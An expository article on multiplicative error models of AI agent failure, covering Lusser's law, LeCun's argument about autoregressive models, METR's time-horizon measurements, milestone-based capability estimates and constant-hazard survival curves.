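# Multiplicative error models of AI agent failure on long tasks

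## The claim that errors multiply, and what it assumes

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. Its actions may be web searches, file edits or computer commands, and a long task can take hundreds of them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on such agents, observes that models able to solve very hard problems in one go still fail at tasks that last for hours, because they forget an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done.

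A popular explanation is plain arithmetic. Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which have to be right, and an agent does each step correctly with probability p. Then the agent finishes the task with probability pⁿ, that is, p multiplied by itself n times. This is the multiplicative model of agent failure, and under it small error rates ruin long tasks:

| Per-step accuracy (p) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
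|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.6% | about 5 × 10⁻²¹ % |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Under this model, an agent that gets 99% of steps right fails nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks. The success rate depends mainly on the expected number of errors, n × (1 − p). A 100-step task at a 1% error rate and a 1,000-step task at 0.1% both have one expected error and a success rate of about 37%.

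The argument is common among people who build and buy agents. The consultancy Oliver Wyman's *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise* warns businesses that a model with 80% reliability per step fails about 70% of the time after five steps. *The Compound Accuracy Problem*, a blog post from April 2026, gives a ten-step pipeline with 90% accuracy per step an overall accuracy of 35%, and blames teams that measure the accuracy of single steps and assume the whole system is equally accurate.

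### Two statements in one formula

People who use the formula often run two different statements together. Write p₁ for the probability that the agent does the first step correctly, p₂ for the probability that it does the second correctly given that the first was correct, and so on, each one conditional on everything before it having gone right. The probability that all n steps are correct is then

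p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for every agent and every task, however strongly the steps depend on one another. But it has almost no predictive content, because it allows the individual factors to fall, rise or fluctuate along the task.

The multiplicative model adds two empirical assumptions to the chain rule. It assumes that every factor equals the same number p, and that any error is final, so the agent finishes the task if and only if it does every step correctly. Either assumption can be false of a real agent, in which case pⁿ is the wrong probability of success, even though the chain rule still holds.

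Any success rate can be written as a power. If an agent completes 60% of ten-step tasks, its per-step accuracy can be given as 0.95, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. This only restates the success rate in different units and is not evidence that errors multiply. The model becomes testable only when someone uses the same 0.95 to predict a 0.6% success rate on hundred-step tasks.

Neither of the two added claims assumes that steps are independent, which is the assumption critics usually attack. If p means the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were correct, the steps can depend on one another and the formula still works, provided p stays constant. The independence assumption is needed when someone tests each kind of step in isolation and multiplies the results. Reliability engineers make the same distinction. For a system that needs all its parts, ReliaWiki's *RBDs and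 Analytical System Reliability* prescribes conditional probabilities when the failure of one part changes the failure rates of others, and the simple product when the parts are independent.

### Lusser's law

The formula comes from reliability engineering. Robert Lusser, a German engineer who joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Huntsville, Alabama, in 1953, worked out there how a system's reliability depends on the reliability of each part. If a system works only when every component works (the components are "in series") and the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs. A stereo with a CD player at 0.97, an amplifier at 0.99 and two speakers at 0.98 each has a reliability of 0.92, lower than that of any of its components. Lusser's colleague Erich Pieruschka pointed out that if n components each have reliability p, the product is pⁿ, which is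 the formula used in the agent argument.

Lusser concluded from such calculations that von Braun's plans to reach the Moon and Mars were hopeless, because the spacecraft would need too many parts. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, six months after Lusser died. His law worked for components in series, but it didn't account for backups or predict how reliable future parts would be.

The analogy between rocket parts and agent steps is also weaker than it appears, because an agent can often rewrite a faulty line of code, whereas a burst valve can't be repaired in flight.

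### LeCun's argument about tokens

The best-known version for language models comes from Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University. It concerns autoregressive models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and feed each token back in as input for the next. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of "correct" answers inside it. If any one token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

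LeCun (2024) showed the same slide in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. In posts preserved on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training, including training on human feedback, can make e smaller, but argued that only giving up token-by-token generation would remove the exponential.

LeCun has acknowledged that the formula assumes errors are independent. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called this "a very strong assumption". By September 2025, he had added the words "assuming independence of errors" above the formula on his slide, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025). He kept the same conclusion below it, although Chen and colleagues report that the length of task leading models can complete has been growing roughly exponentially.

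Fridman asked LeCun whether a model that has gone wrong might be pulled back towards the truth, since training text is mostly true. LeCun answered that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people will ask, but that the space of possible prompts is so large that training covers only a tiny part of it. That may well be right, but it is a reason to expect a high e on unfamiliar prompts. It doesn't answer Fridman's objection, which was about what happens after an error. The formula assumes that the model never recovers from one.

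### The propositions in *Faith and Fate*

LeCun's slides cite *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested that year's language models on multi-digit multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a small optimisation problem. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. GPT-3, given extra training on the tasks, was nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. To explain why accuracy collapses as problems get larger, the paper proves two propositions about how errors build up.

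The first proposition covers n separate applications of the same operation, followed by a step that combines the results and never fails. For example, multiplying a four-digit number by an n-digit number takes n small multiplications and then an addition. If each small multiplication goes wrong independently with probability ε, all of them are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Otherwise, the answer is right only if wrong parts happen to combine into the right total, which the proposition assumes is rare. The probability of a right answer is therefore Lusser's product plus the small probability of this coincidence.

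In the second proposition each application of the operation works on the output of the last, as when a calculation carries digits from column to column. Let sₙ be the probability that the result is right after n applications. There are two ways for it to be right. It was right one step earlier and the new step was correct, which has probability (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁. Or it was wrong one step earlier and the new step landed on the right value anyway, and if c is the most that the chance of such a rescue can be, this adds at most c × (1 − sₙ₋₁). Adding the two gives

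sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c.

When c is zero, this is the multiplicative model, and success falls toward zero. When c is above zero, the bound falls at first and then levels off at c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 1% per step, the bound levels off at 9% for a rescue rate of 0.1%, 50% for a rate of 1%, and 90% for a rate of 9%.

So everything hangs on the size of c compared with ε. Dziri and colleagues took c to be much the smaller, reasonably enough for their tasks, where c stands for blind luck: a wrong carry seldom turns into the right product. An agent that runs a test, reads the error message and repairs its code also returns from a wrong state to a right one, and luck has little to do with it. Nothing in the mathematics forces c to be small in that case. (Nor does the mathematics guarantee a high success rate when c is large, since the ceiling is an upper bound.)

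The paper's own data show that an error in one step does not always make the final answer wrong. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the model's correct answers had at least one mistake in the written working. The paper attributes this to memorization, on the theory that the model had seen many such products in training and could produce the right answer even when its working was wrong.

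Dziri and colleagues also note that the propositions apply to any good but imperfect way of doing the steps, including a person working by hand. People make mistakes in long multiplication, and they check their work. Dziri and colleagues recommended something similar for language models, namely planning modules and methods that refine an answer over several passes. This is a milder conclusion than LeCun's.

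### The assumptions one by one

Getting from the chain rule to a forecast for a real agent takes five assumptions, and they don't all err in the same direction.

The task has to consist of a required sequence of steps, n of them, none optional. Much of what agents do isn't like this. An agent may run six searches when two would have done, and a botched search among the other four costs nothing. Where some steps are dispensable, success is higher than pⁿ. (An undercount does the opposite. If the task has requirements that nobody listed as steps, the formula promises too much.)

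The formula assumes that every step is equally hard for the agent. If the steps differ, using their average accuracy overstates the agent's chance of success. For example, an agent with 99% accuracy on nine steps and 59% on a tenth averages 95%. The formula predicts that it will complete all ten steps 60% of the time, but the actual rate is 54%. When the formula is used to forecast success on a longer task from accuracy on a short one, the forecast will be too high if the extra steps are harder than those in the short task, and too low if they are easier.

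Independence is the assumption whose failure people most often misjudge, since it sounds as though linked errors must make things worse. In a chain where every step has to succeed, linked errors usually help. PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page from a maker of engineering software, gives the simplest case: two parts in series that always fail together are as reliable as one part, so the system does better than the product of the two. Suppose an agent does each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time. The possible success rates are:

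- 59.9% if the errors are independent;
- 95% if all the errors fall in the same runs, for example because the agent misread the instructions in one run out of twenty and got everything wrong from there;
- 50% if no two errors ever fall in the same run, so that each one spoils a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

If a task has a hundred steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed can be anywhere from zero to 99%, depending on how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 36.6%. Errors that tend not to occur in the same run are rarer, though a fixed time budget could produce them, because time the agent uses to get one step right is not available for another. Errors that tend to occur together raise the chance that every step succeeds, but they make backups less useful, since two copies of a part that always fail together are no better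 than one.

Much of the debate over LeCun's argument concerns one kind of dependence, in which an early error causes later ones. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a LessWrong post, quotes a commenter who describes a model that is annotating a chess game and writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. The model then continues as if this were true, and the rest of the game becomes nonsense. This does happen, but it doesn't change the success rate in the strict multiplicative model, because the first error already fails the task. Later errors lower the success rate only if the agent could otherwise have recovered from the first.

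The pⁿ formula also assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. If it can undo some of its errors, its success rate is higher than pⁿ, because some runs with errors succeed in addition to all the runs without errors.

Finally, the formula assumes that only one path is acceptable, or that whoever measures p recognises all the others. Two programmers will fix the same bug with different code, and a grader who compares each step with a single model solution will score one of them as wrong. This differs from recovery because the agent made no mistake. Counting harmless departures as errors makes the measured p too low, so true success is again higher than the formula gives.

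Lost steps, missed recoveries and unrecognised paths tend to make pⁿ too pessimistic. The main reason it could be too optimistic is that later steps may be harder, or that the agent may get worse at them as the task goes on.

### Why the token version is the weakest

When the steps are tokens, nearly all of these assumptions are doubtful, especially the assumption that there is a single correct path. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gives the example "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", which a model may correctly complete with either "Facebook" or "Meta". An essay or a computer program involves thousands of such choices, so the set of correct answers is enormous, and a token that differs from the one in a reference text is usually not an error.

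LeCun's definition does allow for this, since his e is the probability of leaving the whole tree of correct answers, but it matters what counts as leaving. Suppose a model writes a wrong intermediate result and corrects it two lines later. If only the final answer counts, the model never left the tree, because it could still reach a correct answer. Errors are then final by definition, and e is the chance of making an error that nothing later can repair. No one has measured that chance, and there's no obvious reason for it to be the same at every token. If e is instead the rate of visible mistakes, it can be measured, but "errors are final" becomes a factual claim, which is false whenever a model corrects itself. The argument depends on combining the finality of errors under the first definition with the familiar error rate under the second.

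A commenter on *Contra LeCun* observed that models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes reach a wrong result and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise as the text gets longer. The post itself argues that it is enough for a model to have learned to correct small deviations as they appear, even if it hasn't seen every possible mistake in training.

A more careful version of LeCun's argument, in the same thread, does not assume that errors are fatal. If a model's word-by-word probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, the probability that a human would have written the model's text falls exponentially with its length. The mathematics is sound, but *Contra LeCun* replies that the same exponential appears in almost any comparison of long sequences, and that people want text that makes sense, not text that a human would probably have written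 word for word. The argument still gives some reason to expect models to be less dependable in situations unlike their training text, but it does not give a rate at which answers go wrong.

In the post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Stanford researcher Miranda (2026) accepts that the algebra is right and that its consequences are severe. At an error rate e of 1% per token, half of all answers have gone wrong by about 70 tokens, and at 0.1% by about 700. By the same formula, a model whose 10,000-token answers are right half the time has an e of about 0.00007. But Miranda disputes that e is constant, that errors are independent and that they can't be repaired, especially in systems where a checker inspects the output. His example is Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies mathematical proofs. Lean flags an invalid step immediately, so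 the model can go back and try another.

Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length and checking which model fits better: (1 − e)ⁿ, or one with two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. If the two-state model fits better, LeCun's formula is still good algebra but "false as a model of the system we actually run". The result would also bear on LeCun's proposal to replace autoregressive models with energy-based ones, which score a whole answer for how well it fits the question. Miranda's follow-up, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), traces the appeal of that proposal to the charge that autoregressive models commit to one token at a time. If a checker is enough to change the curve, the relevant comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker.

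The claim is more plausible for agents than for tokens because an agent's steps are bigger. A database query either returns the right records or it doesn't, and a later step may depend on the result. But the formula doesn't specify how big a step is. A step could be a tool call, a subtask or even a minute of skilled human work, and the choice changes both the value of p and the plausibility of each assumption.

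## What counts as a step

Per-step accuracy and the number of steps in a task have no meaning until someone defines a step. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has about an even chance of getting through 69 steps in a row without an error. Those 69 steps are a short paragraph of text if a step is a token, but more than eight working days if a step is an hour of skilled human work.

### Regrouping

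The multiplicative model gives the same overall success rate however a task is divided into steps. If a task has 100 steps, each with an accuracy of 0.99, the steps can be grouped into ten blocks of ten. The agent gets a whole block right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and all ten blocks right with probability (0.99¹⁰)¹⁰, which equals 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%. The ten-step pipeline at 90% in *The Compound Accuracy Problem* and a hundred-step task at 99% could therefore describe nearly the same agent doing the same work, divided into steps of different sizes.

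The predicted success rate stays the same only if p and n change together. Measuring 0.904 on blocks but counting the task as 100 steps gives a prediction of 0.004%, while measuring 0.99 on single steps but counting ten subtasks gives 90.4%.

The blocks also have to be the same size. Suppose two tasks have ten subtasks each, but each subtask takes five tool calls in the first task and twenty in the second. If the agent's accuracy is 0.99 per tool call, it completes the first task 60.5% of the time and the second 13.4% of the time. If its accuracy is instead constant per subtask, it completes both equally often. At most one of these assumptions can be true, so choosing a unit means guessing what failures are proportional to.

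One advantage of bigger blocks is that they leave out errors the agent repairs. If a tool call goes wrong and the agent fixes the damage two calls later, the call counts as an error, but the block still ends correctly. An agent with 99% accuracy per call might then complete 97% of its ten-call blocks and 74% of hundred-call tasks, although its per-call accuracy predicts that it would complete only 37% of those tasks. The assumption that errors are final is therefore closer to the truth for blocks than for calls.

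People have used four main units:

| Step | Who counts | Is n known before the run? | Does a better agent take fewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Software that logs the run | No | Not reliably |
| Tool call or turn | Software that logs the run | No | Not reliably |
| Subtask or milestone | Whoever writes the list | Yes | Only if it finds a route that skips some |
| Minute of human work | People doing the task against a clock, or an expert who estimates | Yes | No, because the length belongs to the task |

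### Counting the agent's own actions

Tokens and tool calls are easy to count, but the agent produces them as it works, so the step count n depends on the agent and on how the run goes.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight language models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. Two runs on the same bug could differ 30-fold in total tokens. Most of these are tokens the model reads, since it gets the whole history again at every turn. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average, and the models' ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 bugs that all eight could fix. The models' advance predictions of their own token use were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best.

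The wording of a task also affects how much work it takes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that agents used 29.7% more tokens and took 16.4% more turns to succeed when a full specification of a bug was cut down to a plain prose description, even though the bug and its fix were the same.

The number of turns also depends on the scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the scaffold SWE-agent usually took two to three times as many steps as another, OpenHands. But Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, measured medians of 56 steps for SWE-agent and 60 for OpenHands when both used Claude 4 Sonnet. So there is no fixed ratio for converting one scaffold's steps into another's.

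Failure itself changes the count, because an agent that is stuck often keeps going. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), failed runs of a bug-fixing agent called RepairAgent averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22. Its designers had built it to keep trying until it found a fix or hit a stopping rule. At METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, sorted 31 failed runs of a GPT-4 agent by cause. In 12 of them the agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work. (For o1, a later model, the figure was 2 out of 32.)

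Counting repeated actions as steps inflates p, the per-action accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete half their tasks, one in 20 actions on average and the other in 40 because it repeats itself. Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives p = 0.966 for the first agent and 0.983 for the second, so the agent that repeats itself appears more reliable.

The number of actions in a run is a poor measure of how many chances to fail the task presented. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. This doesn't show that length causes failure, because agents also take more steps on harder bugs. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same bug, the successful ones averaged more steps (44.0) than the failed ones (39.6). That comparison is also confounded, because stronger agents supply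 more of the successes and may take more steps in general.

Some of the extra steps are checks and corrections. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests, tended to fix more bugs, though one agent fixed 78% of them with almost no validation. If n is the number of tool calls, the multiplicative formula counts every test the agent runs as another chance to fail the task. A formula that depends only on n would also predict nearly the same chance of success for two runs on a bug with a one-line fix, in which an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and an agent using GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent made a single edit, ran several checks and succeeded, while the GPT-4 agent made 28 syntax errors and failed.

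### Minutes of human work

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, so an agent can't lengthen the task by looping. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

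For most tasks, METR timed people with relevant experience doing the work. On the main set of longer tasks, these people worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead. METR counted seven research-engineering problems as eight hours each, because people had been told to get the best result they could in about that time.

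The estimates matter most for long tasks, where the multiplicative model makes its most extreme predictions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 are eight hours or longer, and only five of those 31 have a measured human time.

On the longer tasks in the original collection, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR leaves the failed attempts out of its average times. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person longer than that, so dropping the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa defended leaving failures out, saying that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He agreed that counting them would increase the estimated task lengths.

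METR summarises each agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised these horizons by 28–47% but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. An error that stretches every task length by the same factor doesn't harm the multiplicative model, since it only rescales p, as regrouping does. But people presumably fail more often on long tasks, so the error may grow with task length, which would change the shape of the curve of success against length.

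Task length also depends on who is timed, and METR's human minutes are those of a capable newcomer. The current version of the paper, retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes its reference person as someone who knows the field but has no context for the particular task. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and answers to common questions, acknowledges that its times are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job.

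Kwa's post mostly lists misinterpretations of the time horizon. A four-hour horizon means that an agent can replace about four hours of human labour half the time, usually much faster than a person would. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for four hours. Nor does it mean that people can safely hand over any task shorter than four hours, because some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate.

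Kwa also warned that time horizon estimates are imprecise and don't transfer between kinds of work. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a decent proxy for hours of work. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. A failure rate per human minute therefore describes an agent on one kind of task and may not hold for another.

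### From human time to difficulty

Even within METR's software tasks, a minute of human work doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficulty relates to human time, using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks.

Their method comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, which works out how hard each question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AIs and the questions are software tasks. If an AI succeeds with probability P on a task that takes a human t minutes, the simpler of their two models is

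ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

The left side is the log-odds of success. On the right, α is the AI's ability, β is a positive constant that is the same for all AIs, and f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty. METR's standard method in effect makes f linear in the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian required only that f never decrease, and estimated its shape from the data.

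The resulting curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 30-minute task in METR's collection is typically not much harder than a 2-minute one. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian held back whole families of similar tasks and predicted the results on them. Both of their models beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the difference was too uncertain to show which was more accurate. The pooled result is fairly convincing. It doesn't overturn METR's ranking, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's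 horizons seem to track ability well, but in this range they are unreliable as measurements in minutes.

This is a problem for any model that assumes a constant chance of failure per human minute. Suppose an agent completes 80% of two-minute tasks. If every further minute carried the same risk, it would complete 3.5% of 30-minute tasks. With a nearly flat conversion curve, the true figure might be 75%, which would make the failure rate per human minute about 12 times lower on 30-minute tasks than on two-minute ones. A forecaster who extrapolated from two-minute tasks would therefore be far too pessimistic about half-hour ones, but treating the flat stretch as typical would lead to too much optimism about tasks of several hours, where the curve rises again. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the curve stays straight beyond 30 hours, roughly the length of METR's longest tasks.

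The flat stretch may occur because people spend many of those minutes on things that take an AI little effort, such as reading unfamiliar code. The gap between contractors and maintainers shows how much time a lack of context can add. Whatever the cause, the curve compares different tasks, so it is not evidence that an agent becomes more reliable in the twentieth minute of a single task.

### Milestones

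The remaining unit is the subtask. Evaluators have multiplied subtask success rates to estimate an agent's chance of completing a dangerous task at which it almost always fails. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 10,000 full runs to see one success. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed splitting such a task into milestones, starting the agent at each one as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiplying the success rates.

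If a task has four milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, a hundred short runs at each milestone are enough to estimate an overall success rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. This is the chain rule with a separate factor for each milestone, so the steps don't have to be equally hard. But the milestones must be compulsory and come in a fixed order, and the prepared starting points must resemble the situations an agent would reach by itself.

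In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks where they could also measure the true success rate. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths problems. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the last, which ought to suit the method. They ran the agents, built mainly on GPT-4o, 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone. Later milestones started from the work of runs that had passed the earlier ones.

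They graded the full runs in two ways. When success required the agent to submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the milestone estimates were good, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

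The agents were reaching correct answers in ways the milestones didn't allow for. In one problem, the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be worse in realistic work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the bugs in many different orders. Some tasks do fit the assumption, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet in the DeepMind study, where an agent can hardly generate an address before downloading the software. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

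The starting points can also make the estimate too high. On the one task that the method got wrong under strict grading, only seven runs in a hundred had passed the first milestone, and their work was poor, which made the next milestone harder. When the researchers started the second milestone from a solution written by a human, the estimate for the whole task rose to 4.3%, while the true rate was 1%. The probability of passing a milestone after completing the earlier ones depends on how well the agent completed them.

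A product of milestone probabilities also describes a single pass through the task, while a deployed agent may get many tries. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) took a record from the DeepMind study in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They calculated how many further attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the agent could make before the risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps each milestone it has passed.

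## The constant failure rate and the half-life of an agent

The choice of one minute of human work as the step is arbitrary. Dividing each minute into seconds leaves the multiplicative model's success rate unchanged, and as the steps shrink further, the model approaches a smooth curve.

Suppose that in any short stretch of a task, an agent that hasn't failed yet has a chance of failing equal to h times the length of the stretch. The number h is the hazard rate, a term from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Divide a task of t minutes into n equal slices, each with a failure chance of ht/n. The agent gets through all of them with probability (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, and as n grows this approaches

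S(t) = e^(−ht).

This is the exponential survival curve. It falls to one half at the agent's half-life, t = ln 2 / h, or about 0.693/h. An agent with a half-life of one hour of human work has a hazard rate of about 1.16% per minute.

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour of work doesn't depend on how much it has already completed. An agent with a one-hour half-life that has completed three hours' worth of work without failing has a 50% chance of getting through the next hour, the same as at the start. Radioactive atoms behave this way too, unlike cars, which become more likely to break down as they age.

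Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, because e^(−2ht) is the square of e^(−ht). An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks.

The half-life also fixes the task length at which the agent reaches any other success rate. Write T_p for the length at which the success rate is p. Setting e^(−hT_p) equal to p gives T_p = −ln p / h, and since h = ln 2 / T₅₀,

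T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a fraction of the half-life | With a half-life of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 (about 1/3) | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/700) | 5 seconds |

When p is close to 1, −ln p is almost equal to the failure rate 1 − p. Adding a nine to the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore divides the task length by about ten.

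### Ord's proposal

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied this curve to METR's results on its original 170 tasks. If the curve fits, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. The curve would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would have only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

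Ord took METR's chart of success rates against task length for six agents and added an exponential curve for each agent beside the one METR had fitted. METR's curve is log-logistic, meaning that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. It has two parameters, the horizon and the steepness, while the exponential has only one. Ord judged that the exponential fitted some agents better and others worse but did about as well overall, and he preferred it because it was simpler. He gave no statistics for the comparison and left a formal test for future work.

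Ord also checked the constant hazard assumption against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data. METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard gives a ratio of 0.32, which would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes. Ord considered the two ratios close enough, given how noisy the estimates were.

That check can't distinguish the two curves very well. METR read both horizons off its log-logistic curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the ratio of the horizons on that curve as 4^(−1/β), where β is the steepness. A ratio of 0.25 means that β is 1, and the hazard then falls steadily as tasks get longer. The two curves are similar up to the 50% horizon and then diverge. At twice that horizon, the log-logistic curve gives a success rate of 33% and the exponential gives 25%. At eight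 times the horizon, they give 11% and 0.4%. Only results on tasks much longer than an agent's horizon can show which curve is more accurate.

METR found that 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at nearly the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. Ord also listed this as a fact that a constant hazard could explain, but the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* points out that it would follow from any survival curve if progress divided the hazard by the same factor at every length, since that stretches the whole curve sideways. The matching doubling times are therefore evidence about how agents improve, but they don't favour a constant hazard over a changing one.

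METR's results for people fitted the exponential less well. People succeeded on about half of tasks at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard implies 6.25% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at going back to fix a failed part. He also noted that METR had pooled people of different ability, which could explain the result. Even if each person has a constant hazard, the average of their curves falls more slowly than an exponential. In a footnote, he added that tasks of unequal difficulty could slow the fall of an agent's curve in the same way.

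Ord claimed only that agents seemed to fail at a roughly constant rate on METR's tasks, and that the data didn't justify assuming a systematic rise or fall in that rate. He said nobody knew whether the pattern held for other kinds of task. He also offered the exponential as a baseline for measuring departures, and in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that there was one.

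### Other causes of the same curve

Ord also took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sequential subtasks, that an agent has to succeed at every one, and that current agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". Several other explanations would also produce an exponential curve.

The curve contains no information about recovery. Suppose that an agent makes errors at a constant rate and repairs a fixed share of them. Only the unrepaired errors end a run, and they also arrive at a constant rate, so the success curve is still exponential. A half-life of one hour could belong to any of these agents:

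- one that makes an error every 87 minutes on average and never repairs any;
- one that makes an error every 9 minutes and repairs 90% of them;
- one that makes an error every 52 seconds and repairs 99% of them.

The third agent is excellent at recovering from mistakes, and the half-life measures only how often it makes an error it doesn't correct. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons partly to models adapting better to their mistakes, and an exponential fit is compatible with that too.

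The curve doesn't show that the subtasks form a sequence either. If the agent can do them in any order but has to get all of them right, its chance of success is the same product of probabilities.

An agent that never slips but lacks certain skills can have the same success curve as one that slips at random. Such an agent always succeeds at the parts of a task it knows how to do and always fails at the rest. If the parts it can't do are scattered at random through the tasks, at an average rate of h per minute of human work, then a task of t minutes contains none of them with probability e^(−ht). For this agent, the length of a task matters only because a longer task is more likely to contain something it can't do.

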